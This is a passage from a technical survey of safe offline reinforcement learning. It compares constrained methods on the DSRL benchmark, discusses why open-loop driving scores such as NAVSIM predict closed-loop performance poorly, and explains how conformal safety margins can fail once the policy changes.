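The simplest defence against constraint violations is BC-Safe, which trains a policy to imitate only the logged runs that stayed within the constraint limit. It doesn't need a critic, but its errors compound, as in other imitation learning, and it can't do better than the runs it copies.

Other methods improve on the logged behavior while staying close to it. Guo and colleagues first train a diffusion model to reproduce the logged actions, then train a simpler and faster policy to copy them. They then update this policy to raise its estimated reward and lower its estimated cost, with a penalty for diverging from the diffusion model. When the reward and cost updates conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other and averages what remains.

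A different approach is to make the critic pessimistic. CPQ treats any action that is unlike the data as if it were unsafe. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, extend the pessimism to rewards as well as costs:

1. Score each logged state and action by the worst discounted cost that follows within a fixed number of steps.
2. Train a generative model on the logged pairs, and a classifier on the scores.
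3. Generate new pairs by sampling from the model and perturbing the results, and use the classifier to pick out those that look unsafe or unlike the data.
4. While training the critics on the log, push the cost estimates of these pairs up and their reward estimates down.

Pessimism shifts the critic's errors toward overestimating risk, which is safer than underestimating it, but the right degree of pessimism is hard to set. If the critic assigns high risk to everything unfamiliar, the policy with the lowest estimated risk may be to do nothing.

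Both approaches still require knowing whether the policy is within budget. To adjust a Lagrange multiplier β offline, an algorithm has to estimate the policy's cost from the log. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such estimates as highly unstable. Its method, O3SRL, restricts β to five values between 0 and 5. It picks one at random and trains the policy for ten small updates on a combined score, which is the reward minus β times the cost above the budget. It then becomes more likely to pick the values of β that gave the lowest score. When the policy exceeds the budget, high values of β give the lowest scores, so the penalty rises. The algorithm needs only a rough estimate of the combined score, not an accurate estimate of the cost.

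### Matching whole distributions

COptiDICE deals with drift more directly by limiting the change in how often the policy visits each state and action. It gives every logged state-action pair a weight, the ratio of how often the new policy would visit that pair to how often the log does. The weights must be consistent with the dynamics, so that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. Within this constraint, the method looks for weights that give a high average reward and keep the average cost within budget, and it penalises weights far from 1. It then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions in proportion to their weights.

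In the drifting robot example, positions near 80 would need huge weights or would have no logged pairs to weight, so the penalty would discourage the drift that the per-state limit allows. But the method has to estimate the weights and the average cost from the same limited data, and a wrong weight on a few high-cost pairs can change the total a lot.

### Learning which states can still be kept safe

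A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away has not yet broken any constraint. If its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a crash is already certain. A state is *feasible* if some policy could avoid every future violation from it, so the car's state is infeasible.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, build on an earlier method, FISOR, that learns feasibility from the log. Let h(s) be 25 if state s violates the constraint and −1 if it doesn't. The hazard of a state is

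V(s) = the smallest, over all policies, of the largest h(s_t) on the way from s.

A state is feasible if V(s) is at most zero. To estimate V, the algorithm trains a *hazard critic* Q(s, a) towards the target

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′)),

where s′ is the recorded next state. It sets V(s) close to the lowest hazard among the logged actions in s, so it never has to evaluate an action that the data lack. Danger then spreads backwards along the logged runs, from each violation to the states that led to it.

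The policy learns from logged transitions to earn reward in feasible states and to reduce the violation in infeasible ones. Keswani and colleagues' version, FOCAL, also keeps each action close to the logged one and uses the hazard critic to filter candidate actions at deployment.

Feasibility in this sense means no violations at all. Brahmanage and Kumar adapt the idea to a budget. Their method, BCRL, learns the lowest expected future cost after each action and allows only actions for which that cost is within the remaining budget.

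Subtracting each cost from the budget fails when outcomes are random. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a state whose lowest future cost is 6 or to one where it is 0. The average of 3 is within budget, but no action is allowed in the first state. BCRL therefore adds the unused margin, 5 − 3 = 2, to each state's lowest future cost. The new budget is 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, which still averages 5. The policy then always has an allowed action, and its expected cost stays within the original budget if the cost estimates are correct.

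### How often methods exceed their budget

Most of these methods have results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks in which robots run, circle, push objects or press buttons, or a car drives through traffic. Liu and colleagues, who introduced it, collected the data by training several constrained algorithms at many cost limits, pooling the runs, and thinning out those with similar total reward and cost. This left more than 75,000 runs, both safe and unsafe.

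A method's score is its average total cost per episode divided by the limit, and a score above 1 counts as unsafe. The standard procedure averages this score over three limits and three training runs with different random seeds. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents a method called LSPC, lists the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator and 10, 20 and 40 for tasks in the Bullet and MetaDrive simulators.

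The table shows the number of tasks on which each method exceeded its limit in three recent comparisons. Keswani and colleagues used a limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, Chemingui and colleagues used 5 on Bullet tasks only, and Brahmanage and Kumar used the standard limits. All three comparisons used three seeds and 20 test episodes per trained policy.

| Method | Keswani and colleagues (26 tasks) | Chemingui and colleagues (8 tasks) | Brahmanage and Kumar (28 tasks) |
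|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 26 | – | – |
| BC-Safe | – | 7 | – |
| BCQ-Lag (near the log, Lagrange multiplier) | 25 | – | – |
| BEAR-Lag (near the log, Lagrange multiplier) | – | 7 | – |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 7 | – |
| CDT (predicts actions for a target reward and cost) | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| CPQ | 14 | 3 | – |
| LSPC | 11 | – | 17 |
| CCAC (policy and critics take the budget as an input) | – | 4 | 9 |
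| CAPS (switches between trained policies) | – | 2 | 3 |
| FISOR | 0 | 2 | – |
| The study's own method | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older methods fail on most tasks under tight limits, and the feasibility-based methods do much better. I would treat the zeros in the last row with caution, because the researchers who developed each method also ran the comparison. Results for the same method differ between studies. With a limit of 5, FISOR reached 55% of the limit on a task with a running drone and 0% on one with a rolling ball in Keswani and colleagues' tests, but 252% and 128% in Chemingui and colleagues' tests. LSPC exceeded its limit on one of the eight Bullet tasks in Keswani and colleagues' study and on four in Brahmanage and Kumar's, even though Brahmanage and Kumar set looser limits.

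Averages over seeds also hide unsafe policies. On the running-drone task, O3SRL's average score was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. With three seeds and no negative costs, this is possible only if one policy's cost was about twice its budget and the other two policies' costs were close to zero. FOCAL's score of 0.65 on a navigation task, with a standard deviation of 1.10, implies the same pattern. An engineer who trained a single policy with either method could have deployed one that exceeded its budget.

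Averaging over limits can also hide a violation. A policy with a constraint cost of 16 per episode, regardless of the limit, scores 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 for limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.93, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeds the limit of 10.

A policy can also keep constraint violations low without doing anything useful. In Keswani and colleagues' table, CPQ stayed within its limit on 12 tasks, but its reward on all 12 was no better than that of the worst run in the dataset. On the Singapore ship records, CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters among the learned policies, 0.11 compared with 0.30 for the real ships. But its ships averaged 21 metres per second, almost five times the real speed, and its success rate was zero.

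### Rollouts that end in untrained states

An engineer can also fit a dynamics model to the log and train the policy on rollouts generated by the model. The model supplies transitions for actions missing from the log, which should solve the problem of unfamiliar actions. Most of these methods start short rollouts from logged states, as MBPO does, but unlike MBPO they never collect new data. They usually lower the reward where the model is uncertain, because their designers attribute any remaining failures to model error.

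Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. The table shows scores, averaged over six seeds, for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
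| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

A perfect model made the policy far worse on five of the nine datasets tested, though it had little effect on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the uncertainty penalty disappears and all methods that rely on it become the same algorithm.

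The cause is the length of the rollouts. Suppose the logged states are positions 0 to 3, the robot moves at most one position per step, and each rollout starts from a logged state and lasts two steps. A rollout can reach position 4 after one step and act from there, so the critic learns the value of position 4. A rollout can reach position 5 only on its last step, so it never acts from there. The critic therefore never updates its estimate for position 5 directly, but it still uses that estimate to update position 4. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

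An error there can compound. If the network's estimate for position 5 is always 5% above its value for position 4, and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the value of position 4 by about 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.04. After 100 updates it is almost 50 times larger. The policy then moves toward the edge because the critic assigns it such a high value.

In the benchmark, the critic's values rose so high that they would have required rewards of around 100 million per step. The rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, so exaggerated rewards from the model can't explain the values. Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world with 10-step rollouts. Supplying correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed it completely.

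Sims and colleagues' remedy, RAVL, trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. The critics' estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so these states receive the lowest values. Penalties for model uncertainty had helped by accident, because the model's uncertainty also tends to be highest far from the data. Sims and colleagues recommend combining these penalties with RAVL where the model itself is inaccurate.

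These tasks had rewards but no constraint. A cost critic trained on short rollouts would have the same gap, and a policy that minimizes estimated cost could steer toward edge states whose cost the critic underestimates. The cautious choice would then be to use the highest of several cost estimates.

### When the data contain no violations

DSRL's logs contain many violations, but a careful operator's logs may contain none. For example, if a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the log ends in a state that is still safe but would have led to a collision without the intervention. The recorded costs don't distinguish this state from a harmless one.

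The hazard critic can't detect such states. If h is −1 in every logged state, a hazard of −1 everywhere satisfies the training target exactly, so the critic classifies every state as feasible and the policy maximizes reward alone. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* by removing all the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost, measured with three seeds and 20 test episodes, was at most 10 per episode. FISOR was safe on none of the tasks, CAPS on one, LSPC on two and CCAC on three. Nine of these tasks also appear in Keswani and colleagues' comparison, where FISOR learned from data with violations and stayed within the same limit on all nine. On one button-pressing task, FISOR's average cost was 2.6 in Keswani and colleagues' comparison and 280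 in Xue, Yuan and colleagues' test.

Xue and colleagues plotted the states that FISOR's policy visited in a task where a four-legged robot has to circle between two boundaries. Although the policy learned by imitating logged actions, it drifted out of the region the data covered and across the boundaries.

Information about what counts as a violation therefore has to come from outside the log. Their method, PROCO, takes it from a written description of the constraint:

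1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the log.
2. Ask a large language model to turn the description into a cost function that is stricter than the real constraint, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
3. Check that the function flags every known unsafe example and a reasonable share of the safe data. If it doesn't, return the results to the language model and ask for a new version.
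4. Run short synthetic rollouts from logged states, with noise added to the policy's actions, and keep those that end up unsafe.
5. Relabel the log with the new cost function, and train the hazard critic on the log and these rollouts, using the worst of the ensemble's predictions.

The reward critic and the policy still train only on logged transitions, which limits the damage from model errors. The stricter cost function helps because the model has to predict fewer steps before a doomed state leads to an unsafe one. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, longer rollouts made the policy less safe.

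| Base method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The policies are much safer, but they lose half to almost three quarters of their reward. The test was also slightly easier than learning from data with no violations, because Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples per task to check the cost function. When they skipped this check, the policies were much less safe. An operator with no recorded violations would need another way to check the generated cost function.

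## Why tests on recorded data miss closed-loop failures

After training a policy on a fixed log, a team usually wants to test it before it controls anything, and the easiest test uses more recorded data. This is called *open-loop evaluation* because the policy's outputs don't affect what comes next. Researchers have compared it with *closed-loop evaluation* most thoroughly in driving, where they can score a policy on recordings of human drivers and also let it drive in a simulator.

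### What an open-loop score measures

The traditional score is *displacement error*. A driving policy, or *planner*, receives a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Displacement error is the average distance between this path and the one the human took. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that merging left and merging right can produce the same error, even if another car occupies one of those lanes.

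NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real recordings, scores a short simulated outcome instead. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, describe the procedure:

1. The planner receives the recorded sensor data and proposes a 4-second trajectory.
2. A simulated car follows this trajectory to the end, without consulting the planner again.
3. All other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.
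4. The score is N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P)/12, usually multiplied by 100.

N is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. T is 0 if the car is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading, and C is 0 if it brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply. P is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. A car that meets every other criterion but makes only 80% of that progress scores 92. A car that never moves still scores 58, provided nothing is about to hit it.

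Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a hazard. The planner replans as it drives, and the other traffic reacts. The *driving score* is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Here, a car that never moves scores 0.

NAVSIM's short simulation leaves out most of the states that a planner's own driving would lead to. Every test starts where a human driver had put the car and ends 4 seconds later. A 1.5-kilometre drive at 30 km/h contains 45 four-second periods, and the planner would start all but the first from wherever its own driving had taken the car. Over such a short time, a dangerous policy can look much like a harmless one. Of the two drifting-offset learners with b = 0.12, the one that fails is at 0.231 after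 four steps, and the harmless one, which extends its rule beyond the data, is at 0.225.

Replayed traffic can make a planner look better or worse than it is. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues along its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve. If the car slows down where the human did not, the replayed vehicle behind it doesn't slow down. Leaving out replanning can also improve or worsen a planner's results. A planner that replans after half a second can abandon a bad plan before it does any harm, but its successive plans may conflict.

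### Early evidence

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator, while the simulator's expert controlled the throttle and brake. They tested each network at several stages of training, comparing its squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between the two measures had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

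Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recorded data, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial. The crashes usually happened because the network turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and a brief mistake like that barely changes an average over hours of driving.

Some other scores did better. Checking only whether the network chose left, right or straight on raised the correlation to 0.65. Another score counted how often the steering was off by more than 10% of the expert's angle. Codevilla and colleagues used it to pick the best driver from groups of similar networks and were right in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 6 for squared error. They also tried adding up the signed errors over successive steps, which should expose a steady bias like the one in the drifting-offset example, but this didn't improve the correlation.

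In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two later findings. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving quality. The planner that ranked first in open loop in that year's nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, drove poorly in closed loop. Zhiqi Li and colleagues then showed that a small network could match the best planners on nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road or other traffic.

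The choice of recordings explains part of that result, since about three quarters of nuScenes is simple straight driving. AD-MLP, another planner that ignores its surroundings, does very well there. On Bench2Drive's more varied recordings, Guo and colleagues list it with by far the largest displacement error, 3.64 metres, and it completed none of the closed-loop routes. Displacement error can therefore identify a planner this bad if the test scenes are hard enough.

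Displacement error is much less useful for ranking better planners. In the same comparison, UniAD-Base had an error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 46, while TCP-traj had a larger error, 1.70 metres, but a higher score, 60. Another version of TCP had the same error as TCP-traj but completed only 15% of its routes, while TCP-traj completed 30%. The two versions differ in how they turn the network's outputs into steering and braking, which displacement error doesn't measure. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving, and describes how benchmarks have moved towards simulated outcomes.

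### Comparing planners across two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested whether NAVSIM's score predicts closed-loop driving better than displacement error does. They collected published results for planners tested both ways and compared the rankings. A *rank correlation* of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score (p = 0.43), but the figures in their table give −0.14. A negative correlation means that planners with smaller errors tend to drive better, but both values are too weak to be of practical use. With only seven planners, a correlation has to exceed about 0.79 in size to be statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate relationship.

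For NAVSIM they had eight planners with complete results:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision sub-score (N) | Progress sub-score (P) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
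| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90 (p = 0.002), and only 3 of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order, but the approximate 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which finish last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the rank correlation is 0.6. CARLA scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and most of the published figures come from a single run, so the reversal of the top two could be due to chance.

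The planners also differ in network size, sensors and training data. A larger network may help a planner do well on both benchmarks, but that wouldn't make NAVSIM reliable for choosing between two similar planners.

SafeDrive's rank changes the most, falling from third to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because SafeDrive has the best collision sub-score and Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Their own paper casts doubt on this explanation. They say the scoring protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtook it.

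For safety constraints, the sub-scores are more worrying than the reversals. Progress alone has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but collision avoidance has only 0.45. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The driving score also combines infractions with route completion, so a planner that completes every route but hits one vehicle on each gets the same score, 60, as one that covers 60% of every route without an infraction. Even a perfect correlation with the driving score therefore wouldn't show that NAVSIM can predict whether a planner stays within a limit on collisions.

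Asking a model questions about recorded scenes is another kind of open-loop test. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) does this with vision-language models, then has them control a simulated car. MiniCPM-V-4.5 and ZwZ scored almost the same on the questions, 45.5 and 45.1, but MiniCPM's closed-loop score was nearly seven times ZwZ's.

### Comparing versions of one planner

Engineers more often have to choose between versions of a single planner. Guo and colleagues tested 20 versions of their planner, iPad, saved at different points in training. They scored each version on Bench2Drive's recordings with a 3-second simulation similar to NAVSIM's, then tested it in closed loop. The overall score and the progress sub-score correlated positively with closed-loop performance, but the collision and time-to-collision sub-scores correlated negatively, so versions that looked safer on the recordings tended to drive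 worse. Guo and colleagues suspect that the replayed traffic is responsible, because it doesn't react to the car.

Displacement error predicted closed-loop performance better here than in the comparison between planners. Error and performance were negatively correlated, so versions that stayed closer to the expert's path tended to drive better. This fits a Waymo study, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failure rates within one family of networks but not across different architectures.

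Aich and colleagues tried to improve the open-loop score by using the planner's uncertainty. They ran the network several times on each recorded frame, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measured how much its outputs varied. They multiplied the error on each frame by a power of this variation, so that errors counted for more where uncertainty was higher. They tested this on 82 variants of the TransFuser planner, which drove CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres.

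The left-right-straight score that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues correlated at only 0.22 with the driving score in this harder test, and the best of the earlier metrics reached 0.61. The uncertainty-weighted error reached 0.69, or 0.80 when the uncertainty came from disagreement between several networks. The uncertainty-weighted error also clearly outperformed NAVSIM's score, so NAVSIM's correlation of 0.90 may not hold for other planners and routes.

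The weighting seems to work by picking out difficult frames, not by detecting what is wrong with a particular planner. When Aich and colleagues used the uncertainty from one fixed network to weight the errors of all 82 variants, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. Giving more weight to rare, hard moments helps because most recorded driving is uneventful. But the frames come from the expert's drives, so the metric can't cover states that only the planner would reach. The metric also combines several error measures using optimised weights. Aich and colleagues don't describe a separate set of planners for choosing these weights, so the 0.69 correlation may be somewhat optimistic.

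They repeated the comparison with small radio-controlled vehicles. In short staged scenes with traffic lights and crossing toys, the uncertainty-weighted error was the best predictor. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score.

### When the drive outlasts the plan

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores as drives get longer. Their platform turns real recordings into simulated scenes, so they could score a planner's 4-second plans and then let it drive in the same scenes, with images from the same renderer. They compared the open-loop scores of five planners with their closed-loop scores over drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation held up at 4 seconds, the length of the plans, but fell sharply in longer drives.

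Compounding errors would produce this pattern, because the longer a planner drives, the more its states depend on its own earlier decisions. But with only five planners, a correlation is significant only above about 0.88, so the rate of decline is very uncertain.

Training a planner to improve its open-loop score can make it drive worse. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning on an open-loop score to an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive. It scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim with reacting traffic it scores 31.9 and DiffusionDrive scores 45.3.

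Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results into two parts. The first is a change in sensor input, because the simulator renders images that differ from those the planners trained on. To isolate it, they kept the car on the recorded path and changed only the images. The planned paths became much worse, but a learned correction to the network's internal image features recovered most of the lost performance. They call the second part *objective mismatch* and consider it the main cause of the gap. Planners learn to produce complete plans that score well against a recording, but once deployed they carry out only the start of each plan before replanning.

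They define objective mismatch as the difference in closed-loop performance between two versions of a planner. The first is trained for closed-loop driving on the states it reaches itself, and replans at the best interval. The second is trained for the open-loop score on the expert's states, and follows each plan to the end. The difference therefore combines the effects of the training objective, the replanning interval and closed-loop distribution shift.

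The experiment doesn't separate these effects either. Each planner proposed several paths, and the car followed either the planner's top-rated path or the one that the benchmark's scoring formula rated highest. The formula's choices led to better driving, and the advantage grew once the drive lasted longer than the plan. A planner's ratings could be poor because it learned from the wrong objective, or because after a few seconds the car is in states that the planner's training data never covered. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the planner's ratings with the formula's, first in recorded states and then in states the car reaches under the planner's control. If the ratings agreed only in the recorded states, that would suggest distribution shift is the cause.

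Their remedy re-rates the proposed paths during the drive, and it raised DiffusionDrive's score from 43 to 68 in 8-second tests. This doesn't settle the question, because the remedy uses a map and the speeds of nearby vehicles, so some of the gain may come from information that the planner's own ratings lacked.

### What closed-loop simulators get wrong

A simulator lets a planner reach the states its own actions lead to, but may represent those states badly. Zhao and colleagues found that DriveArena, which generates its images with a neural network, sometimes shows different lane markings in the front and rear cameras, and that its intersections can change shape from one moment to the next. HUGSIM reconstructs scenes from recordings and leaves blurred traces around moving vehicles, which planners often mistake for obstacles. Reconstructed images also tend to get worse away from the recorded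 path, as they did in the tests of RoaD, and closed-loop shift moves a planner away from that path.

Collision counts can be wrong too. When Zhao and colleagues scored the human drivers in their simulator, the collision sub-score was 98.2 out of 100. The drivers are unlikely to have hit anything, so the missing 1.8 points probably come from inaccurate vehicle outlines or similar errors. The planners tested without the remedy scored between 93.2 and 97.6, so an error of this size could matter when comparing the best planners.

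The result also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves and how driving is scored. The planner RAP scored 60 among vehicles that follow simple rules for keeping their distance, and 52 among vehicles designed to create dangerous situations. Real drivers are probably somewhere in between. Hydra-NeXt's driving score on Bench2Drive is 66 if slow driving counts as an infraction and 74 if it doesn't.

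Aich and colleagues add that CARLA doesn't simulate potholes or brick surfaces. None of the studies in this section tested its planners in a full-size car on real roads, so nearly all of their correlations compare recorded data with a simulator.

### Starting from perturbed states

An intermediate test starts the policy slightly off the expert's path. It requires images of such states and a way to judge the response, but not a complete simulator. Codevilla and colleagues obtained some of these images by disturbing the expert's steering and recording how it recovered, and others from side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right. The correlation between squared steering error and completed trips rose from 0.39 on ordinary recordings to 0.54 with disturbed steering, and to 0.77 with the side cameras. None of the changes to the error formula improved the correlation as much.

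The evidence comes only from simple steering networks in one simulator. Each of the three correlations excludes the half of the networks with the highest errors on its own test data, so they don't cover exactly the same networks.

In the drifting-offset example, a test from a perturbed start reveals the failure only if it runs for a few steps. Suppose both learners with b = 0.12 start at an offset of 0.25, just outside the data. The expert would push by −0.15. The failing learner doesn't push at all, an error of 0.15, and the one that extends its rule has an error of 0.12, so their one-step errors are similar. But after four steps, the failing learner has drifted out to 0.37, while the other has moved back to 0.24. Even then, neither has broken the constraint, so the test has to either check whether the offset is shrinking or start much closer to the limit.

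The learner with b = 0.09 would also fail the same test, because it doesn't push outside its data either, yet it never reaches 0.25 in normal operation. To know whether a failure from a perturbed start matters, an engineer still has to run the policy in closed loop and see how often it gets into that state by itself.

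## Safety guarantees that fail when the policy changes

Engineers can also set a safety margin by measuring how wrong a robot's predictions have been and keeping the robot at least that far from anything it might hit. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin so that it covers the prediction error with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds only while new situations resemble the measured ones, but adding the margin changes how the robot behaves, which can change the situations it encounters.

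### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Suppose a robot predicts where people in a corridor will walk. Its engineers record 19 encounters and note the largest prediction error in each. Sorted, in metres, the errors are

0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.34, 0.37, 0.42, 0.58.

They want a margin that is large enough in at least 90% of encounters. With n recorded errors and an allowed failure rate of α, the margin is the error whose position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is position 18, so the margin is 0.42 m.

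If the next encounter is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.42 m only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This result holds for any error distribution and any predictor, though a bad predictor leads to a large margin. With fewer than nine recorded encounters, no finite margin guarantees 90%.

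The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 encounters the engineers might have recorded. About one set in a hundred gives a margin that covers less than 70% of new encounters. To get a guarantee for the one set they have, engineers aim for average coverage above 90%. With 1,000 encounters, using the 939th smallest error as the margin gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

The ranking argument requires the new error to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The same condition must hold when a robot uses a calibrated threshold to decide when to stop and ask for help.

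### The margin changes the data

The engineers recorded the 19 encounters while the robot had no margin. Suppose that with a margin it takes wider detours, which make people harder to predict, so that a robot with a margin of q metres needs one of 0.42 + 0.5q metres. At q = 0.42, it needs 0.63 m, and more than 10% of encounters exceed the margin it has. If people became easier to predict instead, 0.42 m would be needlessly large.

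*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The engineer's model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3, so the model predicts that x will fall, but x rises and every run is safe. For runs of length 2, the 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34.

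The engineer then adds a filter that overrides u = −0.3 whenever the model, allowing for an error of 1.34, predicts that x could approach 0 too quickly. In the starting range, the filter applies a u between 0.84 and 1.34. The model predicts that this will raise x, but it actually lowers x, and every run crosses 0. The stronger actions also push the model's error above 1.34 in every run, so the bound no longer holds. Without the allowance for error, the filter would never have applied a positive u, and every run would have stayed safe.

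Few engineers would deploy a model with the wrong sign, but the calibration was correct, and more calibration data from the old controller would not have helped.

### Calibrating for the worst position

Dixit and colleagues break the circle by choosing a margin that does not depend on the policy. Their robot plans its path around the boxes that a detector draws around chairs. They calibrated the boxes in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs:

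1. In each room, run the detector from 2,000 fixed positions.
2. Find the smallest enlargement with which the boxes cover every visible chair from *all* of these positions.
3. Sort the 400 enlargements and take the conformal quantile.

A different planner may visit different positions, but the margin already covers the worst of the 2,000. Only the room is random, and the planner has no influence on that. With failures allowed in 15% of rooms, the margin was 0.75 m. Averaging over positions instead of taking the worst one gave a margin of 0.05 m.

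Boxes enlarged by 0.75 m would block many paths, so the robot treats only the overlap between boxes from successive positions as occupied. In a room where the guarantee holds, every enlarged box contains the chair, so the overlap does too. The overlap shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

Dixit and colleagues varied the closed-loop shift by changing one planner setting, the weight on the remaining distance to the goal. A trial has a missed detection if the space the planner considered free overlapped a chair at any point. The last column shows how much the visited positions differed from the calibration positions, measured by KL divergence.

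| Calibration | Weight | Missed detections | Collisions | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Average case | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Worst case | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

Under average-case calibration, missed detections rose from 54% to 64% with the higher weight, while collisions fell. With about 100 rooms per setting, the rise could be chance, but the fall probably isn't. Collisions can fall even when missed detections rise because a missed chair is harmless if the robot never drives into it. An engineer who counted only collisions would have concluded that the new weight made the system safer, even though its map of free space was wrong in most rooms.

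The table doesn't show that shift caused most of the missed detections. The average-case method limits the share of *positions* with a miss, while the test counts *trials* with any miss. A robot that misses a chair from 15% of positions will miss one at least once in far more than 15% of trials, even without shift. Also, at nearly the same amount of shift (2.09 and 2.04), the average-case method missed chairs in 54% of trials and the worst-case method in 2%.

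On the real robot, the worst-case method was safe in 90% of 30 rooms. The average-case method failed to detect at least one chair in every room and hit a chair in half of them. These rooms held four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the formal guarantee didn't strictly cover them.

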